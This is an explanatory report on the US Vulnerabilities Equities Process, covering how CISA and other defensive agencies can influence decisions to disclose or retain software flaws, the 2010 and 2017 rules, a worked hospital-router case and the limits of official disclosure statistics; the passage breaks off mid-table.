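# The Vulnerabilities Equities Process and the Influence of CISA and Other Defensive Agencies

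## What the process decides and how influence can be observed

The Vulnerabilities Equities Process (VEP) is how the United States government decides what to do with a security flaw that one of its agencies knows about and the product's maker does not. An interagency panel, the Equities Review Board, can disclose the flaw to the maker so that it can be fixed, or retain it, which means keeping it secret so that spies, soldiers or criminal investigators can use it. An "equity" is an agency's stake in such a decision. In the White House's *Improving and Making the Vulnerability Equities Process Transparent is the Right Thing to Do*, Rob Joyce, its Cybersecurity Coordinator in 2017, sorted the stakes into four groups: defence; intelligence, law enforcement and operations; commerce; and relations with partner countries.

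Some agencies on the board are responsible for protecting systems, and others for breaking into them. Outsiders can't easily tell how much influence the defensive agencies have, especially the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), because the government classifies most of what happens in the process. They have to rely on the written rules, a few figures, a handful of known cases and the recollections of former officials.

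### Flaws, exploits and patches

A vulnerability is a weakness that lets someone make a device or program do what its owner does not want. For example, a home internet router might have a settings page that requires a password, but a programming mistake could make the page skip the password check whenever a request contains one odd string of characters. A short program that sends that string and takes over the router is an exploit. Until the manufacturer learns of the mistake, the vulnerability is called a zero-day because the manufacturer has had no days to fix it, and even careful owners have no fix to install. Once the manufacturer learns of it, its engineers write a patch, a change to the software that restores the password check, and send it out as an update.

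*AI Saves the Day—and Could Bring Doom Tomorrow*, a Hindustan Times opinion piece by a security researcher, reports that in 2026 OpenAI used AI models to find flaws in PHP, the software language that runs most of the world's websites. The flaws let anyone run commands on a web server without a password. OpenAI reported them privately to PHP's maintainers in August, and the maintainers spent two months preparing a fix. Amazon caught someone trying to exploit the flaws four days before the maintainers made them public, and within days of publication attackers were using them in the United States, Japan, Taiwan and South Korea. The National Security Agency (NSA) told organisations that could not patch at once to take their sites offline. OpenAI was free to go straight to the maintainers because the equities process binds only government agencies. If an NSA analyst had found the flaws first,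 the board might have had to decide whether and when to tell the maintainers.

### Why one flaw serves both attack and defence

In the Second World War, Allied codebreakers could read messages from Germany's Enigma machine without weakening SIGABA, the American cipher machine, because the two had different designs. Today, governments, hospitals, companies and criminals largely use the same Microsoft and Apple products and the same free software. A flaw that lets the NSA into a foreign ministry's router also lets a foreign intelligence service into the same model in Ohio. The government can close both routes by telling the maker about the flaw, or keep its own access and leave the router in Ohio exposed.

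The argument for sometimes withholding a flaw is that exploiting it can give the government information it cannot easily get otherwise. Disclosure can mean giving up "an opportunity to collect crucial intelligence", according to a 2014 White House post reproduced in the Benton Institute's *Heartbleed*. Joyce added that exploits help investigators identify attackers and gather evidence of crimes. He thought disclosing every flaw would be "tantamount to unilateral disarmament", since rival states and criminals would keep collecting them. He also rejected withholding every flaw, though he observed that many nations choose to do so.

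The weakest step in Joyce's argument is his claim that, because the government knows little about what its adversaries have found, its disclosures are unlikely to close the particular holes they use. The same lack of knowledge gives officials little reason to be confident that adversaries have missed the flaw under review. Whether this step holds depends on how often two parties find the same flaw, which is an empirical question.

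The NSA has its own principle, called "nobody but us", or NOBUS, under which its analysts ask whether anyone else could exploit a given flaw. If exploiting it takes computing power, money or skill that only the United States has, leaving it open poses little risk to American defenders, and the agency sees no duty to get it fixed. Michael Hayden, a former NSA director, gave the example of an encryption weakness that would take "four acres of Cray computers", a brand of supercomputer, "in the basement" to exploit.

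Hayden's example is unusually favorable to the idea. Plenty of useful flaws are ordinary programming mistakes, like the one in the router, and anyone who learns of them can use them. In 2016 and 2017 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published hacking tools taken from the NSA, some of them simple enough for a beginner to use. The market for flaws is another problem. Zero Day's *U.S. Government Disclosed 39 Zero-Day Vulnerabilities in 2023, Per First-Ever Report* explains that sellers who want to offer a flaw to several customers will insist on a non-disclosure agreement, and that flaws bought under such agreements are exempt from the board's review. The exemption therefore covers some of the flaws least likely to be known only to the United States.

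AI further weakens the assumption that nobody else will find a given flaw, which was easier to defend when finding it took a rare specialist several months. Project Glasswing, in which Anthropic gave selected companies and researchers a specialised version of its Claude model, found more than 129,000 verified flaws between April and July 2026, according to the Times Leader's *Fears of an AI cyber apocalypse are a bit premature*. Nobody has published how many of them an American agency already held.

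### From a 2008 directive to the 2017 charter

The process goes back to National Security Presidential Directive 54, a 2008 cybersecurity directive that the government cited on the first page of the policy it adopted in 2010. Judging by its full title, recorded in *Order re Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2016), that policy covered flaws in commercial and government information technology and in industrial control products. The public learned of the process in April 2014, when intelligence officials denied having known about Heartbleed, a flaw in widely used encryption software. According to *NSC backs disclosing software vulnerabilities* (2014), the National Security Council said the government should disclose flaws unless there was a clear national security or law enforcement need to withhold them. President Obama's cybersecurity coordinator followed with a post on the White House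 website, *Heartbleed* (Daniel, 2014). The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, sued for the policy that year. EFF reported that officials first blacked out every reference to "offensive" use, then restored many of the missing passages in January 2016. On 15 November 2017 the White House published a revised charter, *Vulnerabilities Equities Policy and Process for the United States Government* (2017).

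### The agencies and their missions

The NSA breaks into networks to collect foreign communications, and it also helps defend American systems, as it did with its warning about PHP. Its offensive and defensive sides both have a place in the Defense Department's delegation to the board. Under the charter, the NSA also runs the Executive Secretariat, which receives submissions and keeps the records. The Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI), which takes part through the Justice Department, investigates crime and foreign espionage and has an interest in flaws that give access to a suspect's device. The Central Intelligence Agency and US Cyber Command, the military's cyber force, also have offensive interests. Departments such as State and Commerce have interests in diplomacy and trade.

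The charter does not name CISA because Congress created the agency a year later, in November 2018. The charter gave a seat to CISA's parent, the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), and listed two DHS bodies as participants: a cybersecurity operations centre that CISA later absorbed, and the Secret Service, which investigates financial and computer crime.

CISA's *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Program* page and an older page, *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Process*, both confirm that CISA takes part in the VEP, but neither identifies the official who casts the DHS vote. CISA's view is therefore separate from the department's vote. DHS could weigh the Secret Service's interest in an investigation against CISA's interest in a patch before taking a position. Whether it has ever done so is not public.

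Most of CISA's work on flaws happens outside the VEP. The agency takes reports from researchers, helps the maker prepare a fix and then publishes an advisory. If the maker does not respond, CISA may publish as early as 45 days after first trying to contact it, whether or not a patch exists. Flaws reported through this programme do not go before the board. CISA cites section 5.4 of the charter for this exemption. Researchers can therefore report a flaw to CISA without giving the NSA a chance to argue for keeping it secret. Because CISA's largest source of flaws is exempt, the cases it judges on the board will mostly be flaws that other agencies found.

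### Five signs of influence

An agency has influence when it can bring about a decision that the others would not have reached without it. An agency can get the outcome it wanted without having influenced the decision. Suppose the NSA recommends disclosing nine of ten flaws and keeping one, CISA argues for disclosing all ten, and the board follows the NSA every time. CISA gets the outcome it wanted in nine cases, but the board would have made the same decisions without it.

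Healey and Daniel (2026) recall in *After the Flood* that some flaws were so dangerous that the NSA's own hackers wanted to tell the vendor. Daniel is the former White House coordinator, and Jason Healey once worked on strategy at CISA. If the agency with the most to gain from secrecy sometimes prefers disclosure, the disclosure rate could be high even if no defensive agency took part in the process.

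An agency can also influence a decision without getting the outcome it argued for. Zero Day explains that the board can choose a course between full disclosure and full secrecy, by informing only selected organisations or limiting how the government may use a flaw. If CISA argues for disclosure and secures only a limit that nobody else would have requested, it has still changed the decision.

Nobody can observe what the board would have decided without CISA, but outsiders can look for five signs that the agency has influence: it sees the flaw, can assess it independently, changes a recommendation, can stop a decision, and can check that the other agencies carried the decision out.

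An agency must know about a flaw to influence what happens to it, and a formal role in the process does not guarantee that it will. The 2010 policy provided for a board that included DHS. Yet Daniel told Zero Day that between 2010 and 2013 the NSA was reviewing its own finds internally and that "it wasn't being surfaced all the way up" to the National Security Council. If so, DHS probably saw little of what the NSA held during those years, despite its seat on the board.

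An agency that sees a flaw must still assess its significance. One sign that a defensive agency can do this independently would be staff who can reproduce the flaw, find out which power companies or hospitals run the product, and test a claim that nobody else could exploit it. Without such staff, the agency depends on the description written by the submitting agency, which found the flaw and recommends what to do with it.

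CISA has at least some of this skill. Jay Gazlay, its acting associate director for vulnerability management, said in October 2026 that his team had used a leading AI model to turn a minor flaw that could only knock a service offline into one that let an attacker run commands remotely. He also said that before telling anyone to act, "I need to see proof", according to MeriTalk's *CISA Official*. He was describing CISA's ordinary work, so the example doesn't show whether its analysts get the time and technical detail to do the same for a flaw the board is reviewing.

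Even with good analysts, the defensive side has the harder case to make. Officers who want to keep a flaw can usually name the target it gives access to, while those who want it fixed have to estimate harm across an unknown number of systems. Katie Moussouris, a former security strategist at Microsoft, told Zero Day that even Microsoft struggles to gauge the risk from many flaws, because it cannot easily tell how many other firms have built its code into medical devices or banking machines.

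A changed recommendation is the most direct of the five kinds of evidence. The submitting agency proposes to retain a flaw, a defensive agency objects, and the board discloses the flaw or retains it on stricter terms. To establish this, an observer needs to know the recommendation before the objection, the final decision, and whether another agency would have objected anyway.

Formal power to block a decision can give an agency influence even if it never uses that power, because the others will bargain with an agency that could block them. A vote alone does not give an agency this power, because a majority can outvote the agency. Neither does a right of appeal if the appeal only passes the dispute to more senior officials, who may side with the majority.

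Checking matters because a decision in a defensive agency's favour may have no effect. If the board discloses a flaw, someone has to find out whether the vendor received enough detail and issued a patch. If the board lets an agency retain a flaw under limits, someone outside that agency has to know whether its operators follow them. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence says the intelligence community does not track how many disclosed flaws vendors patch, so a defensive agency that wants this information has to collect it itself.

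An agency can have influence without producing any of these signs. NSA officers who expect a fight with DHS may recommend disclosure from the start, so the file would show agreement, with no changed recommendations and nothing blocked. The file would look the same if the DHS representative deferred to the NSA every time. To tell the two apart, an observer would need to know what each agency wanted before the meeting. An aide to Senator Ron Wyden, who has pressed for more openness, told Zero Day that the public does not even know how many decisions are unanimous, how many "involve offensive agencies outvoting defensive agencies", or how many follow an appeal.

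## What the written rules give each agency

Two documents have governed when each agency learns of a flaw and what it can do next. The U.S. government's *Vulnerabilities Equities Policy and Process* took effect on 16 February 2010 as a classified policy, and the public has only a copy with many passages redacted. In November 2017 the government replaced it with the charter, which has ten pages and three annexes, the third of which is still classified.

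Neither the 2010 policy nor the 2017 charter is a law. Schwartz and Knake (2016), in *Government's Role in Vulnerability Disclosure*, described the 2010 policy as an agreement among the participating agencies, with few consequences for any that chose not to take part. Both had worked on cybersecurity at the National Security Council (NSC), which coordinates security policy for the president, and they wanted an executive order to make the process binding. The White House issued the 2017 charter as a policy instead. It applies to every part of the government but contains no penalty for an agency that fails to submit a flaw.

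### How the rules changed between 2010 and 2017

The 2010 policy gave DHS less than a standing seat. The government blacked out the names of the core members, but the readable text lists DHS with State, Justice, Treasury, Commerce, Energy and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) among "other participants", which could join a case "when they have self-identified equities". DHS had to know about a flaw before it could identify a stake in it. The secretariat had to circulate each new flaw to participants by the end of the next working day, but the readable passages do not make clear whether these included departments that joined case by case. If they did not, the core members could have settled a case before DHS knew about it.

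The blacked-out passages might resolve this. In January 2016, ODNI official Jennifer Hudson told a federal court that they covered certain responses to a flaw, the timelines, the identities of some participating bodies, and the handling of cryptographic flaws (*Supplemental Declaration of Jennifer L. Hudson*, 2016). She said releasing the classified parts could seriously damage national security. The judge read the full policy in private and let the government keep the remaining passages blacked out, though he called the question "close" for the names of some small government offices (*Order re Cross Motions for Summary Judgment*). Twenty months later, the White House published the members, timeline and criteria in the new charter. EFF observed that nobody claimed this would do any harm.

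| | 2010 policy (readable parts) | 2017 charter |
|---|---|---|
| Stated aim | Quick decisions that serve defence, intelligence, policing and military operations, with no order of priority | Disclosure, unless there is a "demonstrable overriding interest" in using the flaw |
| Place of DHS | Can join a case when it identifies a stake | Standing member |
| Executive Secretariat | The NSA's Information Assurance Directorate, its defensive arm | The NSA as a whole |
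| Notice of a new flaw | By the end of the next working day | Within one business day of acknowledging the submission |
| Later deadlines | Blacked out | Public |
| If members disagree | Majority vote | Vote, with no majority specified |
| Appeals | To a body whose name is blacked out | Through the NSC |
| Spreading the word after a decision to disclose | DHS coordinates distribution to civilian agencies, states, companies and foreign partners | The submitting agency tells the maker, or delegates the job |
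| Retained flaws | Blacked out | The board reassesses each one every year |

The preference for disclosure is older than the charter. According to Jason Healey's article *The U.S. Government and Zero-Day Vulnerabilities*, President Obama made disclosure the default in January 2014, and an agency that wanted to keep a flaw had to argue its case to a board chaired by the NSC. The charter states this preference in its opening paragraph, the most useful passage in the document for a defensive agency. A DHS representative can cite that paragraph in a meeting but can't use it to stop a vote, because the procedure that follows doesn't enforce the preference. An agency that wants to retain a flaw submits the same three items as one that wants to disclose, and the charter sets no higher bar for a vote to retain.

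The 2017 charter also omits a responsibility that the 2010 policy gave DHS, which was to pass approved information about a flaw to hospitals, power companies, state governments and its other partners. The charter makes the submitting agency responsible for telling the product's maker, on the presumption that this agency knows the flaw best.

The secretariat's formal assignment also changed. In 2010 it belonged to the NSA's Information Assurance Directorate, which Schwartz and Knake described as a strong voice for cybersecurity within the agency. Admiral Michael Rogers, the NSA's director, then decided to merge the directorate with the one that collects foreign communications. Schwartz and Knake doubted that the merged organisation could manage the process neutrally, and were among those who proposed making DHS the secretariat. The charter keeps the role at the NSA, under the authority of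 the Secretary of Defense, and requires the secretariat to "remain neutral and independent". The NSC official who directs the process can give the role to another agency if that agency's head agrees.

The published rules don't give the secretariat power to recommend an outcome. It circulates submissions, joins the talks when agencies disagree, and keeps the records, including those of contested decisions. A biased secretariat could still do some damage, for instance by acknowledging a submission late, since the deadline for notifying other agencies starts from that acknowledgement. The rules alone give no reason to think this has happened, but if DHS suspected it, the records it would need are at the NSA.

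Under the 2010 policy, the secretariat's annual report was supposed to help readers judge how often agencies appealed, how consistent decisions were and how much participants trusted the process. The charter lets the NSC official in charge choose the statistics and makes a report to Congress optional. But a later statute, cited in ODNI's *FY23 VEP Annual Report Unclassified Appendix*, made some figures compulsory.

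### Ten members with mixed missions

The charter lists ten members of the board. Four have a direct interest in using flaws: the Defense Department, which includes the NSA and Cyber Command; the Central Intelligence Agency; the Justice Department, which includes the FBI; and ODNI, which oversees the intelligence agencies. Another four look after systems or industries that an unpatched flaw can harm: DHS, the Department of Energy (the power grid), the Treasury (banks), and the Commerce Department. The State Department and the Office of Management and Budget fit neither group well, though one could reasonably count the budget office as a fifth defensive member because it oversees the security of civilian agencies' computers.

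On this count the two sides are about even, but the count is a poor guide to how the board would vote. The Defense Department runs enormous networks, and the charter lists both the NSA's defensive staff and its intelligence collectors. The department's delegation might want a flaw fixed because American bases use the product. ODNI's entry includes a centre that protects the intelligence agencies' networks. The Treasury looks after banks, but it also enforces sanctions, and its officials may value the intelligence that a flaw in a foreign bank's software would provide.

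DHS has the same problem, since its entry includes the Secret Service. Under the charter, each representative speaks for the head of the agency, so the board would hear one DHS position. CISA could be overruled within the department without the board's records showing it.

The charter is also vague about how votes work. The 2010 policy gave each participating agency one voting member and settled disagreements by majority. The 2017 text provides only that members who cannot reach consensus "will vote on a preliminary determination". With ten members a tie is possible, and the charter has no rule for breaking one. It is also unclear whether a member with no stake in a flaw votes on it. If only agencies with a stake vote, the balance could change from one flaw to the next. For example, Energy would vote on a flaw in power station equipment, but DHS might have few allies in a vote on a flaw in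 a foreign messaging app.

### What members weigh and what they can choose

Annex B of the charter lists the questions that members should consider, in the four groups that Joyce described. The defensive questions cover how widely people use the product and how much they rely on its security, how likely an attacker is to find the flaw, what an attacker could do with it, and whether owners can protect themselves without a patch. They also cover whether the maker would produce a fix after disclosure, how many owners would install it, and whether attackers would study the fix to work out the flaw and use it against owners who hadn't installed it.

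For intelligence, policing and military operations, members consider how useful the flaw has been and might become, whether another method would do the same job, and whether disclosure would expose a secret source or technique. The commercial and diplomatic parts are much shorter and concern the damage to relations with industry or foreign governments if it became known that the United States had known about the flaw.

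The White House's 2014 post had a shorter list of criteria, which Schwartz and Knake reproduce. The criteria included whether the government would notice if someone else were exploiting the flaw and whether it could use the flaw briefly before disclosing it. According to EFF, the government argued in the lawsuit over the 2010 policy that this list was only a loose guideline. EFF thought Annex B was more rigorous and better suited to products that are difficult to patch.

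Annex B does not assign weights to its questions, so two members can answer all of them identically and still disagree about what to do. The questions also differ in who can answer them. CISA can check how many hospitals use a router, and in principle so can any other member. Only the agency using a flaw knows what intelligence the flaw has produced, so other members have to accept that agency's account or ask for evidence it may be reluctant to share. Answers to the defensive questions can also support secrecy. If most hospitals would take more than a year to install a patch, an NSA official could argue that disclosure would alert attackers long before it protected patients.

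The charter gives four options between full disclosure and full secrecy:

- giving certain organisations advice on protecting themselves without revealing the flaw;
- limiting how the government may use the flaw;
- telling American and allied government bodies about it at a classified level;
- informing the maker indirectly.

These options make outcomes harder for outsiders to interpret. A "retained" flaw could be one the NSA may use freely, or one it may use only against a single target while every hospital has instructions to switch off the vulnerable feature.

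### A flaw in a hospital router, day by day

Suppose NSA analysts find a flaw in a router that many American hospitals use. Anyone who sends the router a specially crafted message can take control of it and reach the medical equipment behind it. A foreign defence ministry uses the same model, and the NSA wants to keep the flaw secret so that it can read the ministry's traffic. The days below are business days, counted from a Monday submission, and every agency takes all the time the rules allow.

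Before that Monday, DHS can't act because it doesn't know about the flaw. The NSA has to submit the flaw "as soon as is practicable" after determining that it is new and not publicly known, but has no fixed deadline. The NSA also writes the submission, which must describe the flaw, identify the affected products and recommend disclosure or retention. If it lists one router when the same faulty code runs in six other models, DHS will at first greatly underestimate the danger.

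On day 1 the secretariat notifies the contact person at every member agency. DHS should immediately claim an equity, meaning that it declares a stake in the case. Otherwise it cannot contest the board's decision later, because the charter gives that right only to agencies with a stake.

By day 6 DHS must say whether it agrees with the NSA's recommendation. CISA's analysts therefore have five working days to find out how many hospitals use the router, what equipment sits behind it and how easily someone else might discover the flaw. They must do this without alerting the manufacturer, which knows the product best. DHS objects to retaining the flaw.

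Because of the objection, the NSA must send at least one specialist to talks with DHS and the secretariat. The talks should take place within seven business days, by day 13. They may be DHS's best opportunity, since nobody has voted yet and the NSA can change its recommendation without embarrassment. CISA's analysts can press the NSA to justify any claim that nobody else could find the flaw. They can also propose a compromise, such as retention for 90 days followed by disclosure, or retention combined with advice to hospitals to turn off remote management. If the agencies agree, the board ratifies the result; otherwise, each side's preferred option goes to the board.

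The board meets monthly. If its next meeting falls on day 20, DHS can ask for an earlier one, which the charter allows for an immediate need. DHS can also look for allies. The Department of Health and Human Services has no seat, but any agency can take part in a case if it shows that it has responsibility for, or a stake in, the flaw. Someone would first have to tell the department about the flaw, and the published rules do not assign that task to anyone.

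If the board votes to retain the flaw, DHS has until day 25 to contest the decision and give its reasons. More senior officials on the NSC's committees then consider the dispute. White House staff can also ask for further discussion if the decision raises a policy concern, so a DHS official with a good contact there has an informal way to reopen the case. If nobody contests the decision, it becomes final.

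If the board votes to disclose, the NSA has the same five days to object. If it accepts the result, the decision becomes final on day 25, and the NSA should tell the manufacturer within seven business days where possible, which means by day 32, a Wednesday in the seventh week. CISA ordinarily contacts manufacturers about flaws, so DHS could offer to notify the manufacturer, but the NSA decides whether to delegate the task. The agency that contacts the manufacturer also has to follow up so that the board can judge whether the manufacturer's response is good enough.

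The appeal rules give both agencies five days, but their effects favor the NSA. When the NSA contests a decision to disclose a flaw, the charter delays disclosure until the NSC settles the dispute. The flaw also stays secret while the NSC considers a DHS challenge to a decision to retain it. The charter sets no deadline for settling either dispute, and no published rule prevents the NSA from using the flaw in the meantime. Even if its appeal fails, the NSA gains weeks or months of access to the foreign ministry. The hospitals stay exposed throughout a DHS appeal and benefit only if it succeeds.

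DHS can still act after the board decides against it. The NSA is still responsible for discussing protective measures with the other members whatever the board decides, so CISA can ask again for advice that would protect hospitals without revealing the flaw. If any agency discovers that attackers are exploiting the router, it must report this at once, and talks have to resume by the next business day. CISA may well be the agency that finds out, since it helps organisations that have been attacked. Otherwise, DHS can argue its case again when the board reassesses the flaw, which it must do every year until someone discloses the flaw, it becomes public or other measures remove the danger.

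A researcher could also report the same flaw to CISA. The charter exempts flaws found through "security researcher activity and incident response" from review when an agency intends to disclose them quickly. It has no explicit rule for a flaw that is already before the board when the researcher reports it. CISA could argue that it may handle the report as usual and tell the manufacturer, while the NSA could argue that the board's decision to retain the flaw still applies.

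### Flaws that never reach the board

The router case depends on the NSA submitting the flaw, but the charter lets agencies exclude two broad categories of flaws, those covered by agreements with partners and those tied to sensitive operations. The details are in the classified annex. The agency that holds an excluded flaw keeps its own record of it and reports it directly to the board's chair. The other members learn only how many flaws each department has excluded. DHS might learn that the Defense Department had excluded 30 flaws, for example, but not whether any affected hospital equipment.

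EFF objected that "sensitive operations" could cover almost anything, since practically every offensive use of a flaw is sensitive. That is a fair reading of the published words, although the classified annex may define the category more narrowly. Partner agreements are a more concrete problem because a seller can write one into a contract. Mozilla's *VEP History* (2017) records that the FBI declined to submit a flaw it had paid to use on an iPhone, saying it did not know enough about how the flaw worked. Schwartz and Knake then recommended banning non-disclosure agreements with sellers, a year before the charter. The charter instead accepts that such agreements can limit what the government may disclose.

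The charter does not treat some weaknesses as flaws to review, including badly configured devices, misuse of a device's normal features or engineering tools, and devices built without any security features. This last exclusion could matter for older medical and industrial equipment. If the NSA discovered that an infusion pump obeys any command it receives because its designers never included a password, the weakness would not go before the board, however dangerous it was.

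Under a separate rule, any agency that finds a flaw in government-built equipment that the NSA has certified, or in an encryption function that the NSA has approved, must report it to the NSA. The NSA then takes responsibility for the flaw and makes the submission. Even if DHS staff discovered such a flaw, the NSA would describe it to the board and recommend what to do.

The exemption for researchers' reports favours the defensive side and may be DHS's most valuable gain from 2017. Under the 2010 policy, agencies had to put a new flaw through the process before telling anyone outside it. The policy made an exception for government-funded research that was unclassified and openly conducted, but the agency still had to notify the secretariat. The redacted passages may contain other exceptions.

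### Changes since 2017

The government does not appear to have published an amended charter since November 2017. In September 2026, Daniel was still arguing that the process needed to change because of the large number of flaws being found with AI. New arrangements now exist alongside the process, such as Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse for AI-found flaws that the White House launched in July 2026, according to National Law Review's *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight* (2026).

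The rules in force could differ from the published ones. Officials can rewrite the classified annex without telling the public. The process's annual report must list any change in the board's membership or transfer of the secretariat to another agency, but only a summary of that report must be unclassified. The appeal route depends on an April 2017 presidential memorandum on how the NSC works, and presidents usually issue their own version when they take office. A new president can therefore change who hears an appeal from DHS without changing the charter.

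## What the official figures show

The published rules set out what a DHS official can do to get a flaw disclosed, but not how often those efforts succeed. The government has released very few figures on the process. In 2015 the NSA gave a disclosure rate of just over 90 percent, which officials have repeated since. ODNI later released three counts for fiscal 2023. These figures don't include what any agency argued for or how it voted.

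### Where the 90 percent claim comes from

The earliest official source for the rate appears to be an NSA infographic, *Discovering IT Problems, Developing Solutions, Sharing Expertise*, posted on 30 October 2015. In it, the NSA wrote that it had "historically" released more than 91 percent of the flaws that had gone through its internal review and affected products made or used in the United States.

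The 91 percent figure comes from the NSA's internal review, so it describes only how the agency handled flaws it found itself. The NSA had run that review for many years before the interagency process existed, and by 2015 it was using the results to inform that process. The figure does not count the board's decisions or cover flaws that the FBI or the Central Intelligence Agency found. It also leaves out flaws in products that nobody makes or uses in the United States, such as a telephone switch sold only in Asia. The NSA would have the least reason to disclose those flaws. The infographic gives no starting year or totals, so the NSA might have released 91 flaws or several thousand.

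The other 9 percent is also ambiguous because it combines flaws that the NSA kept for national security reasons with flaws that vendors fixed before the agency told them. If the NSA was about to report most of the flaws that vendors fixed, it deliberately kept far fewer than 9 percent. But the NSA may have been using some of those flaws for years, with no plans to report them.

Others dropped these conditions when they repeated the figure. Nextgov's *NSA chief says agency discloses '91 percent' of zero day bugs* (2015) summarised it as a share of all the flaws the NSA had discovered. Pindrop reported that Richard Ledgett, the agency's deputy director, told an Aspen Institute event that "our historic numbers are around 90 percent, or a little better". Zero Day later described the figure as the government's claim about flaws that go through the VEP, although it came from the NSA's internal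 review and not the interagency board. The government has never published the totals behind it.

If the 91 percent figure is accurate in its original sense, the NSA released most of the eligible flaws before CISA existed, when DHS had little say in its decisions. The best-known statistic about the process is therefore poor evidence that defensive agencies outside the NSA influence it. If anything, it suggests that the release rate would be high without them. The NSA's own defensive staff, however, may have pressed for many of those releases.

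Critics in 2015 concentrated on timing. *NSA Discloses 91 Percent Of Vulns It Finds, But How Quickly?* (Chickowski, 2015) pointed out that the agency had not revealed how long it took to tell vendors. EFF thought the NSA's statement needed "an asterisk or four". Current and former officials told Reuters that the NSA often used flaws in its own attacks before telling vendors, according to a passage that DevX quoted. The infographic mentioned withholding some flaws "for a limited time". An agency could exploit a flaw for three years before reporting it and still count it as released.

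### Thirty-nine disclosures in fiscal 2023

ODNI gave the first counts in a one-page appendix, which Senator Wyden published as the Biden administration was ending. In fiscal 2023 (October 2022 to September 2023), agencies disclosed 39 flaws to vendors or the public through the process. Of these, 29 were new submissions and ten were reconsiderations from earlier years.

Zero Day concluded that the board had previously voted to keep those ten secret. Moussouris, the former Microsoft strategist, inferred that the members had decided at each earlier review that the risk had not grown enough to justify disclosure. ODNI did not explain what changed. Someone else might have started exploiting the flaws, the NSA might have lost interest in the targets, or DHS might have won an argument it had lost before. ODNI also did not say how long the government had kept the flaws, but it could have been years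 if they were like the exploits that the research organisation RAND studied in 2017. The ten cases show that the annual reassessment sometimes ends in disclosure, so a DHS official who loses the first vote has good reason to raise the matter again.

The 39 disclosures can't be used to check the 90 percent claim because ODNI did not publish the number of submissions. If the board disclosed 90 percent of the flaws it considered that year, it considered about 43 and retained four. If it disclosed half, it considered 78 and retained 39. The ten older flaws also complicate the calculation, because they would have counted as retained in an earlier year's rate and as disclosed in this one.

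Jason Healey, the former CISA strategist, told the Defcon hacker conference in 2016 that the NSA probably had dozens of flaws in its stockpile, although he had expected hundreds. Fortune (2016) reported that he based this unofficial estimate on interviews, public documents and budget information, and had "moderate confidence" in it. In The Christian Science Monitor's *How Washington evaluates software vulnerabilities*, he explained that a stockpile of 5,000 seemed unreasonable because it would mean that everyone else was finding only a tiny fraction of what the NSA kept. An agency that retained four flaws a year for ten years would hold about 40, so Healey's estimate is compatible with the 90 percent rate. It may not be independent confirmation, since the NSA had already published the rate.

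Google's threat researchers counted 100 zero-days that attackers exploited in 2023 and 90 in 2025, according to Computer Weekly's *Spyware suppliers exploit more zero-days than nation states*. The 39 disclosures are a substantial number by comparison, but Google counted flaws that attackers had used, and perhaps nobody had used most of the 39. The ODNI count also omits the exempt flaws that researchers report to CISA, so it doesn't show how many flaws CISA helps to fix.

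ODNI gave the number of patched flaws as unknown because the intelligence community does not collect it. This is odd because the charter tells agencies to follow up with vendors. Either the agencies were not following up, or nobody was passing the results to ODNI.

### What the reporting law requires

ODNI produced the appendix because a 2019 statute requires it to report on the process. This reporting requirement is the only part of the process that Congress has written into law. The appendix cites section 6270 of Public Law 116-92, but ODNI seems to have swapped two digits, since the correct number is 6720 according to the U.S. Code's *Title 50—War and National Defense*.

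Each year the Director of National Intelligence must send the House and Senate intelligence committees a classified report giving the number of flaws that agencies submitted for review, the number they disclosed to each vendor or to the public, and the number they excluded from review, by category. An unclassified appendix must give the total disclosed and the total known to have been patched. In March 2022 Congress made publication of the appendix mandatory. Zero Day reported that this requirement covers appendices back to 2018, but that the Director's office had released only the 2023 appendix.

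The committees can therefore work out a disclosure rate, which the public cannot. But the law does not require the director to tell them what the submitting agencies recommended or how the members voted. Wyden's office told Zero Day that the classified reports were not enough for proper oversight. The law also does not require the director to send the reports to the homeland security committees, which oversee CISA.

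The director also had to file a one-time report by March 2020, listing by title the officials in each intelligence agency who decide whether a flaw must go to the board, and describing how they decide. An agency that significantly changes its criteria must tell the intelligence committees within 30 days. So if the NSA began submitting fewer kinds of flaw, the committees should find out, but nobody would have to tell the public. CISA is not an intelligence agency, and this part of the law does not require anyone to report what it does on the board.

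Another statute, 50 U.S.C. § 3242, covers flaws and hacking tools that the intelligence agencies buy. It requires an annual report, but the agencies may classify all of it. Published totals would help outsiders estimate how many flaws the exemption for seller agreements might cover.

ODNI does not appear to have published an appendix for fiscal 2024 or 2025. The law lets the director skip a year only by notifying the committees that Congress has already received the same information in the annual report that the charter provides for. There would then be no appendix to publish, but it isn't clear whether this has happened.

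### The same rate with different influence

If agencies submit 100 flaws in a year and the board discloses 90, the submitting agencies may have recommended disclosing those same 90 and retaining the other ten. If nobody objected and the board approved every recommendation, the result would have been the same without the defensive agencies. This is plausible, since Healey and Daniel recall that the NSA's own hackers wanted to disclose some dangerous flaws.

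In another version, the submitting agencies recommend disclosing 60 flaws and retaining 40. DHS and its allies object to 30 of the proposed retentions, and the board discloses those too. The government would report a 90 percent disclosure rate in both versions. Defensive agencies would have caused none of the disclosures in the first version, where everyone agreed from the start, and up to 30 in the second. That number could be lower if other agencies would have raised the same objections.

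The disclosure rate would also be 90 percent if the submitting agencies recommended disclosing all 100 flaws and the intelligence members persuaded the board to keep ten secret. In that case, the only visible influence would come from the offensive side.

The disclosure rate can change even when the government keeps the same flaws secret. Suppose the board reviewed 100 flaws and disclosed 90. If the NSA then used AI to find another 100 minor flaws and the board disclosed them all, the rate would rise to 95 percent, with the same ten flaws still secret. The rate also leaves out flaws that are exempt from review. If agencies had withheld 50 more flaws from review in the original example, the government would have disclosed only 60 percent of the 150 it knew about, but it could still report 90 percent.

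The official figures also don't show how severe the flaws are. The ten retained flaws could affect an obscure accounting program or half the hospital routers in the country. One severe flaw kept secret could do more harm than dozens of routine disclosures prevent. *Auditing the Government's Vulnerability Stockpile*, a 2024 law review article, illustrates the risks of secrecy with WannaCry and NotPetya, two destructive attacks of 2017 that relied on a leaked NSA exploit.

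The White House could also change the rate. Healey told Zero Day that the 90 percent figure was one of the few places where a president could "set the dial on how much they liked defense vs offense". He said he could easily imagine the Trump administration reversing the default, so that agencies kept a flaw unless they had a reason to disclose it. If the rate then fell to 70 percent, the cause might be the new default rather than weaker arguments from CISA.

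### Figures that would measure influence

The government could learn much more about influence by counting disagreements and what came of them.

| Figure | What it would show |
|---|---|
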